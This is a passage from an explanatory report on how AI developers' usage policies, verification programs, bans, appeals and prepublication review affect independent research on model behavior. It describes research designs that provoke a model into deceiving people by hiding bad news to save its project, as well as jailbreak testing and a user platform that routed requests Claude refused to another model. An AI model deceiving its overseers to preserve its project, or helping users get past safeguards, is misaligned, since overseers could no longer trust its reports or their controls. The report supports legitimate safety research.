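| Experiment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questionnaires about values | Allowed | Allowed | The questions seek no harmful content, and repetition breaks no rule |
| Simulated suicidal users | Unclear; forbidden if they ask for methods | Unclear | The rules on self-harm have no stated exception for tests |
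| Provoking the model to deceive | Unclear; jailbreaking needs authorization | Unclear | The rules mainly protect people, but some cover the creation of false content |
| Persistent hostility toward the model | Allowed | Allowed | Anthropic exempts research; OpenAI's known rules concern harm to people |
| Fine-tuning a small model on outputs | Forbidden without authorization | Unclear; a classifier is probably allowed | Anthropic restricts all training, OpenAI mainly substitutes for its models |

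Neither policy restricts the values group's 10,000 questionnaire conversations. Anthropic asks Claude similar questions. According to Goa, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked directly, consistently gave itself a 15 to 20% probability of being conscious across a range of prompts. An outside group could repeat that test from an ordinary account. It would need to be careful only if it later trained a classifier on the answers or added questions asking for dangerous instructions.

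**Simulated suicidal users.** Suppose researchers invent 40 people in varying degrees of distress, hold a 20-turn conversation with the model as each of them, and ask clinicians to rate its replies. Writing in character deceives only the model, and neither company's rules on impersonation address that, so the researchers can study whether the model recognizes danger, responds with care and suggests help.

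If a simulated person asks the model how to die, that is "soliciting methods" under Anthropic's wording, even if the researcher hopes the model will refuse. Leaving the question out lowers the risk of breaking the policy, but the group then learns nothing about the most dangerous kind of failure. The group should ask for written authorization before including such prompts. Testing the public app instead of the API adds the problems with accounts and automation that Gorijavolu and colleagues met. Claude's ability to end conversations should matter less here, because Anthropic designed Claude not to use it when a user seems at risk of self-harm.

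**Provoking deception.** In a typical experiment, the model works as an assistant at an invented company and learns that an honest report would lead managers to cancel its project. The researchers ask for the report and check whether the model leaves out the bad news. They never tell it to lie, and no real person receives the report. Both companies would probably accept this version, although neither clearly permits it.

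Small changes can make the design riskier. If the researchers replace the invented company with a real one, the model may create misleading information about that company. If they use a jailbreak to make the model deceive, they need Anthropic's authorization. If they present the false report to participants as genuine, they are also deceiving people. The group should therefore describe the actual prompts when it asks for permission, since "a study of AI deception" could mean any of these.

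**Persistent hostility.** A group could compare 250 conversations in which a user insults the model with 250 in which the user makes the same requests politely. Anthropic's exemption covers this experiment, and the polite conversations help show that the insults have a purpose. But the exemption applies only to cruelty toward the model. If the hostile messages include threats against a real person or slurs against an ethnic group, the policy's rules on harassment and hate could still apply.

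**Fine-tuning a small model.** Researchers might train a small open-weight model on 5,000 of Claude's answers to find out whether it picks up Claude's tendency to agree with users. Anthropic requires authorization for this even if the group never releases the small model. If the group used ChatGPT's answers instead, it could argue that it does not intend to replace an OpenAI product. That argument would be weaker if it published the trained model as a free general-purpose assistant. The group could avoid both companies' rules by taking the answers from an open-weight model, but it must then check that model's license.

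### Why the developers restrict these uses

Anthropic says its policy is meant to prevent "real-world harm." When it announced the 2026 revision, it cited state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Preventing such harm is a reason to restrict experiments that reach the public, such as planting false pages on the web, but hardly a reason to restrict an invented report that stays on a university server.

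The developers also can't easily tell good intentions from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from an attacker. Similarly, a question about suicide methods may come from a researcher's simulated user or from a person in danger. Mistaking a person in danger for a researcher may do far more harm than interrupting a study. That is a good reason to apply filters to unknown users, but a weaker reason to refuse permission to a research group that has identified itself and explained its study design.

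The limits on training also have a commercial purpose, which is to keep competitors from using a model's answers to copy abilities that were expensive to create. That concern is reasonable when someone is training a general-purpose assistant, but not when they are training a classifier that can only recognize refusals. OpenAI's wording fits this purpose better than Anthropic's, which restricts training either one.

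The cruelty clause instead reflects concern for the model's own welfare. Anthropic presented Claude's ability to end conversations as part of exploratory work on "potential model welfare", and considers it uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. Anthropic exempts research from the clause, but if a model can suffer, it can also suffer in an experiment. The usual defense would be the same as for animal experiments, that the knowledge gained justifies the harm, which again favors small and carefully planned studies.

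Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejects the concern. Goa reports that he argues Anthropic trains Claude on documents that treat its consciousness as an open question, which teaches it to behave as if that uncertainty were real. Whoever is right, the dispute is a reason to let outsiders run stress experiments. They could check, for instance, whether apparent distress also occurs in models from companies that don't train on such documents.

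### Verification programs and the gap for behavioral research

Developers have tried to solve the problem of intent in cybersecurity and biology by checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the usage policy "still applies in full" in the company's cybersecurity program, which has had three levels since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
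|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized attacks on computer systems, developing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

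An independent researcher applying for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A university applies as an organization and gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the program no longer allows static or long-lived keys. A lab whose students share one key for months would have to change how it runs its experiments.

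The higher levels suit companies better than universities. For Red Team Access, an organization's internal team needs evidence such as a security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a year-old program that pays outsiders for reporting bugs. It also needs proof of the testers' experience, such as professional certifications, published research or an internal test report. Anthropic keeps data from program members to monitor for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

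Red Team Access lets members use Claude to attack other computer systems whose owners have given permission. It doesn't authorize them to attack Claude's own safeguards, so it is of little use to someone who wants to red-team Claude.

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, which began as a pilot in February 2026, also checks users' identities and gives trusted users more freedom for defensive work. Security researchers who need even more permissive models can express interest in an invitation-only program. As in Anthropic's program, trusted users must follow the ordinary policies, according to OpenAI.

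OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers access to vetted organizations whose proposed work fits their institutional mission. Members may use the access only for the research in their approved application, so a laboratory approved for vaccine design can't test the model's views on bioethics under the same permission. Members confirm that they have controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over prohibited use. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. Biosecurity research is listed as a possible use, so a proposal to test whether the model gives dangerous biological advice might qualify if OpenAI approved that specific purpose.

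There seems to be no equivalent program for research on model behavior. Anthropic presents its two programs as examples and could add others, but it names none for this field. OpenAI's cybersecurity and biology programs don't cover a psychologist who wants to simulate patients in crisis or a computer scientist who wants to fine-tune a small model on ChatGPT's answers.

A program for behavioral research would also need a different design. A biologist wants Anthropic to loosen a safeguard that interferes with their work, but a researcher who studies how Claude treats suicidal users needs the safeguards the public encounters, because loosening them would change the behavior being studied. That researcher needs permission to send certain prompts to the ordinary model and a note on the account explaining why. The standard "Research Use" addendum that Davidson and colleagues propose could grant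 that permission without changing the model.

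## What happens when a research account is flagged or suspended?

A developer's monitoring software cannot distinguish a research group that has no written authorization from any other customer sending dangerous prompts. For example, a group testing whether ChatGPT gives harmful advice about pathogens might use a program to send it 2,000 questions on the subject over two weeks.

### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

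OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the procedure for GPT-5 and later models. Software sorts each request by risk. If an organization (the account that a group's members share) repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organization's access to the model. A program left unattended for two weeks could keep sending requests past that deadline before anyone reads the email, so the group should have someone watch the account owner's inbox.

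OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. A notice of such a check doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. For some customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, a cybersecurity error can arrive partway through an answer. A program that saves only the text would then record the truncated answer as complete.

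Safety filters can ruin a measurement even if the developer never acts against the account. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents complete long chains of software tasks, planned 2,335 runs for each model. For one frontier model, a safety filter declined 87.8% of the runs, which would leave about 285. The model passed 90.9% of the runs the filter allowed, but the researchers left it out of the ranking. Those runs were not a random sample of the tasks, so a score based on them could have been misleading.

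Anthropic warns API customers based on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". Neither company says where its thresholds lie, or whether they depend on the number of violating prompts or on their share of the total. If they depend on the share, a small group that specializes in red teaming will reach them long before a company with many ordinary users does. For example, 500 dangerous prompts are 5% of the traffic on an account that sends 10,000 requests, but only 0.5% if a whole department sends 100,000 requests from one account. The secrecy has a purpose, though, because people who knew the thresholds would know how much misuse they could get away with.

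The companies also differ in when they involve a person. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has described a process in which employees confirm or correct the software's finding before the company notifies the customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions human review and warnings in connection with blocks on individual users. The company acknowledges that it is still calibrating its safeguards and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

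OpenAI can block an individual user only if the customer labels each request with a "safety identifier", a code for the person who made it. OpenAI designed these codes for businesses whose products have many users, but a laboratory could presumably assign one to each student. If one student's cybersecurity tests crossed a threshold, OpenAI could then suspend that student instead of the whole laboratory. However, OpenAI fully blocks an identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, and it can't currently undo a full block. A mistake would therefore affect fewer people than suspending the laboratory, but it might be harder to reverse.

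### What a suspended group loses

Colleagues who had nothing to do with the flagged prompts may lose access too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how Belo, where 60 employees used Claude, lost access after a message about a breach of the usage policy. The message didn't explain which rule Belo had broken, and the company could respond only through an online form. In a university laboratory with a shared account, one doctoral student's jailbreaking study could interrupt another's work on protein data.

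Researchers may also lose research credits during a suspension, because OpenAI's credits expire after 12 months and it lists no exception for time spent under suspension. A grantee who spends two months on an appeal may have only ten months left to use the credits. If OpenAI never restores the account, the unspent part of the grant is presumably lost.

Saved work is usually easier to recover than the account itself. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, but it may restrict what they can retrieve depending on the violation. Researchers who use the API can better protect their work by saving every prompt, answer, date and error code on their own computers as the study runs.

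An unfinished series of measurements is harder to replace. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of how well models simulate users, recorded 26,880 valid answers for each model it tested through an API. Six models later became unavailable through their original providers, though the paper mentions no ban. The researchers reached them through other providers, with different hardware or software arrangements, so they didn't interpret differences from the original answers as changes in the models themselves.

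Sometimes no substitute exists. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that researchers went back to eight model variants they had tested and found that the provider had withdrawn four on July 15, 2026, a month after the measurements. They could no longer tell whether an earlier failure came from the models, the provider or their own software, so they withdrew one of their findings. Their account had not been suspended, but a group that lost its account in June and recovered it in August could face the same problem.

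### Appeals and ban statistics

OpenAI has separate appeals for warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. Users normally appeal through a link in the notification email. For a warning or closure, OpenAI asks for the account details and an explanation of why the decision was wrong, where a research group can describe its study and attach its ethics approval. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that a review will restore the account. Its cybersecurity restrictions on access last seven days, and customers who can't wait that long can contact support.

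Researchers get no special procedure. In the FAQ for its credit program, OpenAI tells people who think their research led to a ban that it supports responsible safety research, but it refers them to the ordinary appeal. It doesn't say whether the people who decide appeals take a research purpose into account.

If Anthropic bans a user, they must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If it puts a whole organization on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Anthropic warns that replies currently take longer than normal because of a recent launch. Neither company gives a deadline for its decision.

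Some users also report that the procedure doesn't work as described. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an anonymous subscriber wrote that the notice contained no appeal link, only a general instruction to contact the help center. The subscriber sent screen recordings to support and was still waiting for an answer two days later. Nothing in the thread suggests that this person was a researcher.

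From July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. That is about 3.3% of appeals, or roughly one ban in 850. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or 4.2% of appeals. From January to June 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. These rates are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and people may appeal months after a ban.

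Anthropic's bans may be wrong more often than the low reversal rate suggests, because more than 96% of the bans in late 2025 apparently drew no appeal. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban, and a student banned by mistake may switch to another company. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so the rate measures how often it reversed its own decisions.

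The totals are even less informative about researchers, because Anthropic doesn't separate research accounts from others, or API accounts from chatbot subscriptions. It also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to what people ask Claude, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. If one in every 10,000 banned accounts had belonged to a researcher, Anthropic would have banned 145 research accounts in half a year, and this wouldn't be visible in the totals. The figures also leave out warnings, throttling and filtered answers, any of which can interrupt an experiment.

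### Reported suspensions and warnings

In one of the best-known cases, the film concept artist Reid Southen showed in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce characters and scenes from famous films. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened another account to continue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites an article by Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as evidence that companies had suspended good-faith researchers "without warning, justification, or an opportunity to appeal". Southen is one of the paper's authors, so the paper doesn't independently confirm his account.

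In September 2024, OpenAI emailed some users who had asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning, warning them to stop or risk losing access to the model. Recipients posted the emails online, and some complained that they had only mentioned the model's reasoning in a prompt. Many researchers who study model behavior likewise ask models how they arrived at an answer.

The largest recent group of complaints concerned OpenAI's verification program for cybersecurity, whose first tier is now called Daybreak Blue. On August 19, 2026, users began to report in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that their access had disappeared without notice. Five researchers told TechCrunch the same, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI announced in the same week that it had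 paused some model training over security concerns, but SentiSense concluded that the two events were separate.

OpenAI blamed a technical problem in its verification process, wrote "This was our error", and asked affected users to verify their identity again. This didn't work for some of them. One user in the forum thread, who had had access for more than a month, reapplied on the advice of support staff and then received a message that the account was ineligible. Support replied that it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user failed three times, and the website then blocked further attempts. These reports are anonymous, but they fit OpenAI's published rules, under which reapplying doesn't guarantee access and support staff can't override a verification decision.

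A developer can also restrict research without suspending anyone. In December 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, said that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access during a four-month safety pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The pilot examines whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

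None of these is a documented case of an academic losing an account for studying a language model's behavior. Longpre and colleagues, many of whom do such research, report that companies have suspended researchers, but they give few details of individual cases. Most other complaints come from anonymous users who don't publish the prompts that preceded the suspension, so outsiders can't judge whether the developer was right. No developer publishes the number of research accounts it suspends. Wrongful removals do happen, as OpenAI admitted in August, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate how many researchers they affect.

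### Could software tell researchers from people who misuse a model?

Developers also have good reasons to close some researchers' accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic calls them "working scientists" and doesn't claim they intended harm. They were using Claude as a tool rather than studying it, but they had hidden their location, their purpose or both.

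In the first case, Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform disguised its users' location by routing their traffic through the United States, and its developer built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

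In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. They connected through rented servers in the United States and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated provided limited help. But such research could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic, and a developer that waited for proof of bad intent might act too late.

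Anthropic is the only source for these cases, and it withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgment. Hiding a location is also weak evidence of a dangerous purpose, because a scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude at all, even to analyze harmless data. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

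Software that looks only at prompts can't tell a researcher testing safeguards from someone who wants to cause harm if both send the same prompts. Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 want to cause harm and 100 are testing its safeguards, and both groups send the same dangerous questions. A classifier that catches 90% of them flags 90 accounts in each group. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 99,800 customers, that adds 998 accounts, and only about one flagged account in 13 belongs to someone who wants to cause harm. Better software could reduce the 998 mistakes, but separating the 90 researchers from the 90 dangerous users would require information other than their prompts.

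Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about biology. In the two cases that involved toxins and venoms, its classifier let most of the work through, and the company banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge can be used to heal or to harm, and that it is safest to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

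Information about the account helps more than the prompts do. In a third case, a virus researcher reached Claude through a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers from one account. The account had a randomly generated email address and shared internet connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. An account looks quite different when a university group registers it under its own name, pays with a university card and uses it to send the same questionnaire 10,000 times.

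But some legitimate studies share these suspicious features. Gorijavolu and colleagues wanted to simulate chatbot users in different places and circumstances, which requires the same kind of disguise. A laboratory whose students share one key may resemble a reseller. A developer can't rely only on a customer's description of the work either, since one user in Anthropic's report posed as a US defense manufacturer while working on a Chinese anti-torpedo system. Software could use the suspicious features to decide which accounts a person should examine first, and that person could ask the university to confirm the study.

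Closing accounts automatically is also least effective against people who hide who they are. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. An honest research group can't do the same without breaking the rules, so it has to stop work while it appeals a mistaken ban, possibly for months.

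## Can the developer review a paper before publication?

Researchers can usually publish without showing the developer a draft. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research papers about its API, including work on safety and bias problems, and doesn't ask to approve them. It asks researchers to report any safety or security issue immediately, but doesn't set a waiting period between the report and publication.

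OpenAI is vaguer about papers on security or misuse, where it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". That could mean fixing a flaw before the paper appears, or asking the authors to leave out a working attack. The policy doesn't oblige them to agree. The rules are slightly stricter for social media, where OpenAI tells people not to post outputs that may offend others. A post advertising a paper on racial bias might break this rule by quoting offensive answers that the paper itself could include.

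Anthropic's commercial terms also contain no right to review papers, but the company has a separate rule for security flaws. Suppose the values group notices that the API occasionally returns part of another customer's conversation. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers to report such a flaw and not to tell any third party about it until Anthropic gives them written notice. Read literally, "third party" could include a co-author at another university or a journal editor. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate when flaws are disclosed and supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but it sets no deadline for giving notice.

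If the group instead finds that Claude abandons its stated values after 20 rounds of argument, it doesn't have to wait to publish. Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't cover adversarial testing of its models or problems with their answers. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail to reproduce them, but sets no rule about publication.

### How review rights come with deeper access

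A confidentiality agreement can create prepublication review without mentioning it. A developer can hardly claim secrecy over answers that any customer can buy for a few cents, but it has a stronger claim over material that isn't public, such as an unreleased model, the full text of a model's reasoning, or figures on how its own staff use AI. It will usually want a confidentiality agreement before it gives a researcher such material. The researcher then needs the developer's consent to publish anything that draws on the protected material, and the obvious way to get consent is to send the company a draft.

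OpenAI's 2024 early-access terms added no such duty, but its bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find particular flaws, have been stricter. In 2025, OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated its biology safeguards. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications, so an academic who won the bounty could be unable to publish any of the work.

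Developers often set similar conditions for testing a model before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of leading AI models, publishes its terms in unusual detail, so they show what a developer might ask of a university group. In September 2026, METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared in Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks.

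Secrecy can also limit whom researchers consult while they work. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A university group under similar rules couldn't present early results at a department seminar or ask a statistician outside the group to check them.

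Since "review" can mean anything from a privacy check to a veto, a researcher should ask five questions about a clause before signing it:

- On what grounds may the developer object? "User privacy" is much narrower than "any non-public information".
- Who decides whether an objection is justified? It could be the developer, the researcher or someone independent of both.
- How long may the review take? Without a deadline, a developer can hold a paper until the model it describes is obsolete.
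- What may the developer do about an objection? A right to comment is very different from a right to delete a passage or block the paper.
- May the researcher tell readers that a review took place and what it changed?

### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

Anthropic has published enough about one collaboration to answer most of these questions. In February 2026, it began working with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, all of which wanted to study how people use Claude. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise its own team lacked. It also already had relationships with all three and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

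The researchers did not see any conversations. They wrote questions, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, and a tool called Anthropic Insights used Claude to answer them for each conversation in a sample. For open-ended questions, the tool then grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude described each cluster. The researchers received the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster. Anthropic dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

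The questions went through several checks before Anthropic applied them to its users. Its Societal Impacts team helped the researchers phrase them so the tool could handle them, and assessed the proposals for legal risk. Anthropic says it did not steer the questions toward findings that would reflect well on it. The researchers then tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and could revise them one last time. Finally, Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the questions against the standards they apply to the company's own research.

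Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. All came from people on consumer plans, so the studies didn't cover businesses or API customers. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, which let METR compare usage before and after. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed some before handing over the results.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
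|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people divide work with AI | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Source of conversations | Claude.ai | Claude.ai | Claude Code |
| Clusters redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus one entire question | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those clusters | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish, even if the results were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic's main account of the pilot, for example, includes a result that might be unwelcome to a company worried about liability: Stanford's group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of conversations, often on legal or financial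 questions.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share. Having researchers decide is better than leaving it to the communications department, but these researchers are still Anthropic employees, and the company describes no way for a partner to appeal to anyone outside it.

The researchers had about 60 days to analyze the results and send Anthropic their first write-ups. Anthropic has not published a time limit for its own review. It checked how the write-ups described the method, the tool and the data, and requested some corrections to descriptions of how Insights works. Anthropic doesn't explain what would have happened if a group had refused to make them.

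Anthropic published the percentages, gave the researchers a brief reason for each redaction, and released the exact results they had received. Outsiders can therefore check whether a paper reports those results accurately, but they can't check the results against the conversations.

### Control over the text and control over the data

The pilot gave Anthropic little power over the papers, but Anthropic controlled much of the material behind them. It supplied the sample, the tool and the model that interpreted the conversations, and it decided which results to release. A contract clause that protects the manuscript doesn't make researchers less dependent on the company for their evidence. The values group, by contrast, controls its own material because it writes its own prompts and keeps every answer.

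Some of Anthropic's redactions had a clear purpose. It shared most clusters that described misuse of Claude but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. These redactions would barely affect a study of how people use Claude at work, but they would remove the main evidence from a study of jailbreaking. Readers could not tell how much that study had lost from the small overall percentage redacted.

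The removed Oxford question is harder to judge. Anthropic strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the tool produce misleading descriptions, so it withheld all the results for that question. It may well have been right. The problem was foreseeable, since questions that worked on WildChat, whose conversations are casual and creative, sometimes failed on real Claude traffic. But Oxford couldn't inspect the conversations to test the suspicion. Anthropic could have checked the descriptions for private information, then supplied them with a warning and let the Oxford group decide whether to use them. Its figure of 3.33% doesn't include this question, and its statement that redactions affected less than 5% of each study doesn't mention the omission, which readers can find only in a footnote to the appendix.

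A dispute over accuracy could become difficult. In its advice on interpreting the results, Anthropic warns that Claude tends to exaggerate problems when it labels clusters. For instance, it may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and it will report a fault in every conversation if the question requires one. In Anthropic's earlier tests, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster, but those tests covered conversation topics, not judgments about Claude's behavior.

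The warning is sound, but a company could also use it to dismiss an unflattering result. If a group reported that Claude flattered users in 12% of conversations, Anthropic could reply that the tool overstates flattery. Nobody outside the company could check this, because only Anthropic holds the conversations. A researcher can reduce the problem by giving Claude fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and by testing the same question on public conversations labeled by hand.

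Privacy is a good reason for keeping the conversations closed. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in credits to try to identify users. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. That will protect people better but also hide more of the rare behavior that safety researchers are often looking for.

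### METR's terms with OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers' control over publication has varied across METR's agreements. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR obtained better terms in early 2026 for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which could veto the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

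Each company could still redact or anonymize non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its choices, including the decision to offer this option.

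| METR's publication | Developer's power over it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | OpenAI approved publication |
| Risk report on four companies, early 2026 | Redaction of non-public information and silent exit, but no veto | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit it | METR signed off the edited text |
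| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of the danger that its models might pursue goals nobody intended. Anthropic could have blocked the review, which was its strongest formal power, but this power did the least visible damage. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers had relatively few secrets to reveal because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

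METR had much deeper access for the November assessment. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR accepted no payment, although companies it works with give it access and let it use their models for free. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

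METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because clear descriptions of some redactions would have revealed the confidential information.

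Access of this kind still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more consequential point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

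Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. METR reported that it saw none that would, but readers can't examine the reasoning. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

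A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a trusted verdict may not be enough. An auditor can certify a company's accounts because accountants have agreed standards, but researchers have no settled method for assessing whether an AI might escape human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop such standards while it relies on opaque judgment. On this view, redacting evidence does more harm in AI research than in an established field, because other experts need that evidence to check whether the method works.

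METR's record shows that an organization can accept secret information from a developer and still criticize that developer. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. But readers can't tell from published criticism how often developers suppress criticism, because a blocked report leaves no public trace unless the contract requires one.

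Reviewers can also judge redactions better when they see the document both with and without them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. In a later review, METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another risk report.

### The FrontierMath agreement

METR could at least tell readers about its agreements. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, accepted a contract that barred it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of the company's o3 model. Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians to create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and published a paper about it that November. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and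 solutions.

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding in its paper that day. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was funding their work. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the company's results.

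There is no evidence that OpenAI changed the paper or cheated on the test. The secrecy still mattered, because for six weeks readers thought the benchmark had no tie to any of the companies it would rank. A researcher who checks only whether a contract protects the findings could easily miss a secrecy clause like this one.

### The yardstick of clinical trials

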